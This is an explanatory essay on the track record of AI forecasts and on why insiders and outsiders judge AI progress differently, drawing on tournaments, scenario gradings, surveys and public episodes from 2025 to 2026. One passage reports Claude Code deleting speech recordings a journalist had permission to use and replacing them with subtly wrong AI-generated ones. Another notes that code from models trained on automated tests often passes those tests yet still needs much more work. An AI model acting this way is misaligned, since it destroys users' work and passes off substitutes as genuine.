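The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It mainly concerned long-term dangers to humanity, but 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The tournament ended the month before ChatGPT's release, so it recorded what some insiders expected before hindsight could affect their memories.

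The table shows the chance each group gave to the results that AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

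The first three questions were about how high a score would go, so the percentages presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. A well-calibrated forecaster would give such results about 50% on average, since outcomes should land above her median as often as below it. By that standard, the experts did reasonably well on QuALITY, while the MMLU result badly surprised the superforecasters.

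These forecasts only partly support the claim that people in the field saw the progress coming. The experts thought it more likely than the superforecasters did, but on average they gave it only about a one in four chance.

Across the resolved questions, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, but on climate technology they did worse. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.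 Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and this happened to help them with AI.

A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than either, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is good evidence that outsiders forecast less accurately, though the questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy.

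Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

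### Five problems out of fifteen

Experts on the institute's later panel also underestimated AI. In November and December 2025, they predicted the best score any model would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, already matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

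That score came from the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The problem set changes over time, so models could score lower on a later set, but the institute says the final answer to its question will still be at least 33%.

The set also had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's report, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so by the reader's count GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that some model could solve. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would still solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, but a lucky result is more likely when several companies are testing models.

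### AI 2027 against 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It describes AI companies automating their own programming and then, during 2027, building AI far more capable than people. The authors included many dated predictions so that they could check them later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

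The authors reached that figure by averaging their results by category. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than what AI can do with it. The authors were assessing their own work, though the figure they chose is less flattering than the simple average.

The individual results vary a lot:

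- Programming: the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.
- Revenue: OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- Valuation: the scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
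- Time horizon: METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in one version of the authors' model but at 66% of the pace in the graph they first published, which contained an error.

The authors also graded AI's effect on the speed of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them said that slow growth since then mattered less to the grade. The same author wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. That fits the figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later.

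A scenario like AI 2027 also differs somewhat from a forecast, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland himself expected slower progress, and by early 2026 his median date for full automation of programming was in the early 2030s, so the shortfall counts less against him than against the scenario.

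At 65% of the predicted pace, the final leap in *AI 2027*, from automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would move the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is still about two decades earlier than the expert panel's median date for AGI. If the panel is right, *AI 2027* will prove much less accurate than its first-year grade suggests, but if AI keeps to the slower schedule, the panel's error will be far larger than the scenario's.

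### Ninety percent of whose code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced and wrote that the change he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs.

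In that sense, the prediction almost certainly failed. After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double that estimate for the prediction to be correct.

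Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a more generous interpretation, that Amodei meant his own company. Greenblatt quotes an interview about seven months after the prediction in which Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked again, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not all. Greenblatt, who had also talked privately to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared software. Including single-use scripts would bring the figure closer to 90%, but he doubted that most people would understand the claim that way.

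Amodei gave no probability, so Greenblatt inferred one. If "three to six months" means the most likely date was about four and a half months away, Amodei would have put the chance of success within six months at roughly 65%. That gives him a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42, which is worse than a 50% forecast would have scored but much better than the tournament's forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

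The prediction may have come true late. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). But this was another informal remark from someone with a product to sell, and he didn't explain what he was counting. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year, expecting to find it laughable, but concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly because his remarks were "too facile". The argument is now more about which lines of code should count than about what the software did in 2025.

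### Famous predictions are not a sample

*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025, and most of the failed ones overestimated AI progress. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. The only prediction graded simply as correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who said no system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. But *2025 in AI predictions* describes its selection as a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

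Such a collection can be very misleading. Suppose 100 researchers guess when AI will pass some test, with five guesses for each year from 2026 to 2045. AI passes it in 2035, so their average guess is almost exactly right. But journalists write about the five who said 2026, and by 2027 their readers conclude that AI researchers always exaggerate.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post about what AI would be like by 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says he got nearly everything right, though one of his mistakes was expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did. Alexander also worked on *AI 2027* and had a reason to praise him, but the post does seem to have been unusually accurate. But many people have written about the future of AI, and readers are much more likely to hear about the one who was right. *AI 2027*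 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement because people were already paying attention to him when it came out.

The tournament avoids both problems because its participants committed to answers before anyone knew who would be right. But its organizers chose the questions, and a different set of tests could have made the experts look better or worse.

### Workers' fears for their jobs

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among the rest. Roughly half of the workers put the chance below 5%, and a smaller number of very worried people pulled the average up.

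Workers don't usually exaggerate the risk of losing their jobs. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they put the chance of this happening within a year, for any reason, at 13%. The actual rate was about 16%.

Hartley and colleagues then looked for signs that AI was already eliminating jobs. They compared occupations where language models could speed up many tasks with occupations where they could speed up few, before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing workers, vacancies should have fallen more and layoffs risen more in the more exposed occupations. For every additional 10 percentage points of AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both differences could be due to chance.

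It is too early to judge the 20% forecast, though the researchers conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". They first asked all workers the question in March 2026, so the two-year forecast period ends in March 2028. They found no clear sign of job losses from AI, but their vacancy data stop in February 2025 and their employment data in late 2025, before that period began. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people are misreading their experience of AI or correctly anticipating losses that haven't happened yet.

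The employment data also don't rule out a sizable effect. The margin of error allows for the monthly rate of moves into unemployment to be up to about 0.37 percentage points higher in an occupation with AI use only 10 points higher. Over two years, that would mean nearly nine extra moves into unemployment per 100 workers. The method could also miss job losses that affected all occupations equally.

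One of the team's additional checks did find a significant effect. It used a measure of exposure that Anthropic had based largely on how people use AI, and found that vacancies fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because companies that already need to cut labour costs may be quicker to adopt AI, in which case demand for workers would have fallen before AI was adopted. It will be difficult to decide in 2028 who was right for the same reason, since an employer can blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

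Workers who used AI more thought they were more likely to lose their jobs. Ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation. In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT didn't make people more afraid for their jobs. People may learn something from months of use at work that they can't learn in half an hour. Another possible explanation is that people whose jobs AI can do use it most.

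### Knowing the software and knowing the public

Forecasting AI's capabilities and forecasting its effects on society seem to be separate skills. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about both. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of that year.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
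|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human reference score = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

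The forecasts of test scores were mostly close. Actual revenue was almost twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Many participants seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still below actual revenue.

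About three-quarters of the participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. They and OpenAI's staff knew the software well but misjudged how outsiders would respond to it. The participants overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, and OpenAI's staff had underestimated how much people would like ChatGPT.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

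Kokotajlo's 2021 post was also more accurate about the technology than about its effects. He predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise. But *AI 2027* was closer on OpenAI's revenue than on SWE-bench scores, so real-world effects aren't always harder to predict. Epoch AI suggests that people may predict them less well partly because there is less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

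Medians don't show whether the people who best predicted test scores also best predicted revenue or public concern. That would require comparing each person's accuracy on both kinds of question. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose fears about the distant future to believe.

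More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

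## Episodes in which insiders and outsiders saw the same systems differently

Between August 2025 and November 2026, several public arguments about AI left a record of who held which view and, often, which models they had used. Surveys of experts and the public measure the gap between them but seldom include these details. A single episode can't show how common an opinion was, but it can be evidence against an explanation of the gap if the people involved held the opposite view from the one it predicts.

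### GPT-5 and what people compared it with

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Early testers loved it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, but the general response was lukewarm. New Scientist took the model's modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. An article in The Conversation (2025) speculated that the release might bring an end to ever more complicated models.

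METR's time horizons showed no stall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that, at a 50% success rate, GPT-3 could complete programming tasks that take a person nine seconds, GPT-4 tasks of five minutes, and GPT-5 tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon grew by a factor of about 27 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, less than the factor of 33 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but over 29 months instead of 34, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1. Epoch AI found both improvements consistent with the long-term trend, and METR (2025) thought that AI's ability to work on its own might recently have grown even faster than the trend.

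GPT-5 looked less impressive beside its rivals. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model on trend in METR's test and in advanced mathematics, but about level with Google's and xAI's models on science questions and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. Marcus reports that on the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. That bet was about OpenAI's lead over its competitors, which the company could lose while AI as a whole kept improving at the usual pace.

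Some of the evidence for a slowdown came from tests on which earlier models had already scored too high for later ones to improve much. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks he meant, one of his two examples was MMLU, on which GPT-4 had already scored 86%. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores could still rise substantially, GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model, solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

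Sam Altman published figures showing how few people had been using OpenAI's reasoning models. Before the release, less than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan used one on a given day. Within days, those shares had risen to 7% and 24% (quoted in Willison 2025). Because these figures count only daily use, the share of users who had ever tried a reasoning model was probably higher.

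These figures seem to be a reason to expect a warmer reception, although Fast Company (2025) used them to explain the muted one, on the grounds that so many people weren't using AI to the full. Someone who had only used the older GPT-4o should have found a reasoning model much better, while someone who used OpenAI's o3 every day would have noticed little change, because GPT-5 performed about as well as o3. The people who complained online may have been heavy users for whom the new model was a small step.

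Faults in the launch also made the comparison less fair. GPT-5 relied on a router, software that decides which model should answer each request. The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison quotes this post too). Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes the anger that followed. OpenAI had also removed older models that people had grown attached to. Even after the release, 93% of free users didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, so many of them could have called GPT-5 a disappointment without seeing what it did best.

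Insiders also disagreed with one another. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an AI safety researcher lengthened his forecasts because progress in 2025 had been on trend, not unusually fast as he had thought plausible. He now thought automating all AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough.

Both Marcus, a critic of the industry, and Obsolete, which argues that progress is continuing, blame expectations for the letdown. Obsolete traces them to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which reached the public less than four months apart. GPT-3.5 had finished training almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so the public saw in one winter what had taken OpenAI much longer. Anyone who took that pace as normal would probably have found every later release slow. This is one way the overnight-success story could make people underestimate AI, though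 nobody seems to have asked the disappointed users whether they reasoned like this.

### An essay with 80 million views

By February 2026, the most prominent complaint was that the public hadn't noticed how good AI had become. That month Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that builds writing software on top of other companies' models, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI*, in which Shumer (2026) says he is no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to a finished program that the AI has already tested. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience soon, and compares the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic.

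Shumer thinks people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 were right at the time, but that their experience is now out of date. He also says the free version is more than a year behind what subscribers get. He advises paying $20 a month, picking the strongest model instead of accepting the default, and spending an hour a day giving it real work.

The post had more than 80 million views by 13 February, according to @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. In Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, Shumer says the reaction was much more extreme than he expected and that he didn't mean to scare anyone.

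His use of METR's data was careless. In @IT's summary of the longer version, he says that a year earlier AI could complete tasks that take an expert about ten minutes, that it could now complete five-hour tasks, and that the length doubles about every seven months. Going from ten minutes to five hours takes nearly five doublings, or almost three years at that rate. He adds that progress is accelerating, but the doubling time would have had to fall to about two and a half months to fit his figures.

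In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objects that Shumer gives no data for his claim that AI can build complex apps without errors. METR's figure covers only programming, and is for tasks that a model completes half the time. Other users had mixed results with similar tools. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English speech sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were subtly wrong.

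Marcus agreed that something had changed. A programmer he trusts told him that one could now describe a program, leave the AI to write it and sometimes get the right answer. The programmer thought this made the software more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right. He and Shumer had used similar tools and seen similar improvements, and differed mainly over how often the AI got the right answer.

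Some critics accepted everything Shumer said about the software. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but call his tone irresponsible. They work with the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, and see AI as a tool that gives ordinary people new abilities. Their examples include a father who used Google's Gemini to find care for his seriously ill son. They differ from Shumer only in their evaluation of the technology, so demonstrating a better model would not resolve the disagreement.

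Others attacked Shumer's motives. In Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, the editor Jeffrey Bilbro dismisses the essay as AI-generated and says Shumer has a vested interest in hype. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post replied that if AI had written something that caused such a stir, this supported Shumer's argument. It would show that AI can write something people share, but not that it can practise law.

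### Karpathy's two groups

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, gave a calmer account of the disagreement in a post on X on 9 April 2026. He described two groups talking past each other. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and was still laughing at its mistakes. The other paid for the best agentic models, which carry out long tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

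He thought both groups were right about what they had seen. OpenAI's voice mode could fail at a silly question in a viral video while its paid programming agent, Codex, spent an hour successfully reorganising a large program. Willison (2026), who quoted the post the next day, pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Most people would expect the AI that talks to be the most advanced one, so they could easily mistake a two-year-old model for the latest technology.

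Karpathy argued that paying more wouldn't necessarily change a person's mind, because recent progress was concentrated in technical work. This is partly because of how companies train their models. InstructGPT learned from people's preferences, which are slow to collect and hard to judge consistently. For programming, a company can instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

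Suppose a model has to repair a function that calculates sales tax, and an engineer has written ten tests with known answers. The model writes 50 repairs, of which four pass every test. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make repairs like those four more likely, and nobody has to read any of the 50. A company can repeat this with a vast number of problems. It can't do the same with letters of condolence, because no program can reliably check whether a letter has the right tone. Karpathy added that businesses pay more for technical work, so the companies put more of their effort into it.

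Epoch AI similarly warns that its finding that progress has sped up may not apply to tasks whose answers are harder to check. *AI #196*, a roundup by the blogger thezvi from late November 2026, gives an extreme example of this contrast. It reported that Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic had put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The same roundup calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. Its author follows AI for a living, so he is very unlikely to have based that view on an old free model.

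Few people belonged to Karpathy's second group. Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users in mid-July 2026, according to OpenAI executives (The Next Web, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI said its models had more than a billion active users (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026)). By these counts, less than 1% of OpenAI's users used Codex weekly, though the counts may define a user differently and nobody has audited either. Other companies' agents had users too, and more than a million people were using Codex for work other than software, but a typical ChatGPT user had probably never watched an AI model work for an hour.

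### A call to slow down

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His warning had 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed with him.

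Axios described a split between most people, who found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, and many of those who built it or used it obsessively, who feared it could destroy humanity. The column contrasts a manager, who uses AI to look things up and improve her emails, with an Anthropic data scientist, who watches it improve all day and discusses it with like-minded people at night. Both are types rather than people anyone interviewed, and the claim about "most people" doesn't come from a survey. The description seems plausible as a rough picture, but it leaves out people who fit neither type, such as a programmer in an insurance company.

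Laboratory staff had also seen models that nobody else could use. Axios notes that they work with new models weeks before the public gets them, and see early training results for future models months ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report that by late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. He estimates that one 36-hour research run inside a laboratory uses about 31 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), roughly ten times what the most expensive $200 plan would allow in the same period. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders won't be able to get the same access by paying more.

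The people who speak out are not a random sample of staff. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at two of these laboratories, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

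Futurism cites a poll from earlier in the year in which 70% of Americans already said AI was moving too fast and about 64% thought the general population was unlikely to benefit from it economically. By September the company leaders and most of the public agreed about the pace but disagreed about how much AI could do. By 24 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described AI's risks in *Behind the Curtain* as a problem of today rather than the future.

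### Testing five explanations

People usually explain these disagreements in one of five ways: insiders have access to better models, they use AI for the tasks it does best, they have money or friendships at stake, outsiders pay more attention to how AI affects their own lives, or outsiders haven't updated an old impression.

Suppose Marta, the bookkeeper who gave up on chat assistants in 2023, gets the best available model for a month. If her only problem was poor access or an old impression, she will agree with the researchers about what AI can do. If the kind of task matters most, she will be impressed when the model reconciles accounts, where the totals have to match, and less so when it writes to a difficult client. If she cares mainly about her livelihood, she may be very impressed and like AI even less. If insiders exaggerate because they benefit from it, she will find that the model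 does much less than they promised.

Unequal access best explains the autumn of 2026, when laboratory staff had seen things that others hadn't. It explains the reaction to GPT-5 poorly, because OpenAI gave many more people a reasoning model and received many complaints. It also can't explain why Marcus and Shumer disagreed, since both could use the same public models.

The kind of task explains more of these cases. For *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic study, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and the company's staff how much time AI saves them. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Much of the staff's work presumably involves programming, which would produce such a gap. But the staff also have better models and more practice, and they were answering their employer's survey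 about the kind of product it makes. A better test would give the same model to programmers outside the laboratories and lawyers inside them. The survey also suggests that "modestly useful" understates how useful AI is to about a quarter of the Americans who use it at work.

Financial interest is harder to test as an explanation because it fits almost anything insiders say. Praise for AI can be seen as salesmanship, and Axios notes that critics see warnings of disaster as marketing based on fear. Such warnings might also help a company that is already ahead if they slow the pace of development. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be wary of her because a laboratory pays her. Financial interest probably affects what company leaders say in public, but the superforecasters' answers suggest that it isn't the only reason for experts' optimism. Sceptics have interests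 too, since someone known for predicting AI's limits would lose standing if those limits disappeared.

Social pressure can affect people's views even when they are honest. People who spend their nights and weekends with colleagues who share their hopes and fears may become more certain of both. Coxon's resignation shows that one insider could break publicly with his employer, but his warning was an extreme version of what many colleagues already feared.

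Many outsiders know that AI is improving but still don't welcome it, because their attention is on their own lives. Goldman wrote at the end of 2025 that insiders kept trying to impress people who wanted answers about jobs, costs and who would benefit. She considered public scepticism a rational response to what was at stake rather than a failure to understand AI. Insiders and outsiders seem to reason from their own jobs in much the same way, though those jobs are very different. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be capable of 80% or more of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, those who expected AI to take on more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

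Shumer relies most on slow updating as an explanation, and it certainly fits Marta. But slow updating is easy to confuse with a difference in access. Someone who talks to ChatGPT's voice mode this morning has a recent impression of an old model, and telling her to try again won't help unless somebody also tells her which model to try. Slow updating can't explain the reaction to GPT-5, because the people complaining had used it that day. Insiders can also be slow to update their views of the public. Altman said in February 2026 that people were adopting AI surprisingly slowly, given what was possible, and Axios found that executives at several leading laboratories were surprised by how negative public opinion was. In 2022, OpenAI's staff had misjudged the public in the opposite direction.

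Access and the kind of task therefore explain much of the awareness gap in these episodes, while outsiders' concern about effects on their own lives explains more of the evaluation gap. The evidence for lag is mostly anecdotal because none of these sources followed the same people from an old model to a new one.

### The sceptical reply

Experiments show that people readily generalise from a few answers, so people who program all day may overestimate AI for the same reason that people who don't program may underestimate it. Shumer saw AI write software and concluded that lawyers and doctors were next, but software is unusual because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. A lawyer may learn that a clause in a contract was wrong only when somebody sues years later, and a model can't learn much from a test that takes that long.

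Even programmers may misjudge how much AI helps them. A METR experiment from 2025 found that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them feel faster. Another found that AI-generated code that passes its automated tests often needs much more work before it is usable, a weakness of training models on such tests. Both experiments predate the models that impressed Shumer, but distrust was still common among developers in 2026. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, only 4% of 1,149 developers fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*.

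Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broadest version of this argument. He compares METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI reliably completes only much shorter tasks at work than the benchmark suggests. The length of the tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier.

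This is strong evidence against using METR's chart to predict what an office will look like next year. It is weaker evidence that AI progress has slowed, because the tasks people hand to AI depend on their habits and trust as well as on the model. Naam also says AI's real abilities are impressive. He objects to forecasters who treat a benchmark as if it measured ordinary work.

The economic figures fit Naam's account better than Shumer's. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was apparently not the main constraint on software, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. An outsider looking for better apps on her phone has little reason to think programming has been transformed.

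Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI. According to the US Census Bureau, 22% of American firms used it in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. Randall (2026), in *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist*, also reports that business use was lagging behind the hype. A count of firms makes AI look rarer than it is, because it gives small firms the same weight as large ones. Tech Trenches cites a Gallup survey from May 2026 in which 52% of American workers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 15% used it every day, up from 4% in 2023.

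Insiders can reply that companies always take time to reorganise around a new technology, and Shumer said the effects would need time to spread. Danish workers who hadn't used ChatGPT for tasks it could speed up blamed a lack of training and their employers' restrictions more often than they blamed the software. But adoption would also be slow if AI were less useful outside programming than insiders believe. Layoffs don't settle the matter either. American employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about one in five, but for only 1,265 in October, and companies can cite whichever reason sounds best.

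More data from inside the laboratories would help distinguish between the two possibilities. Anthropic's staff report saving very large amounts of time, but Naam notes that the company has not published data on its own use of AI as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore can't yet check whether the time saved leads to finished work.
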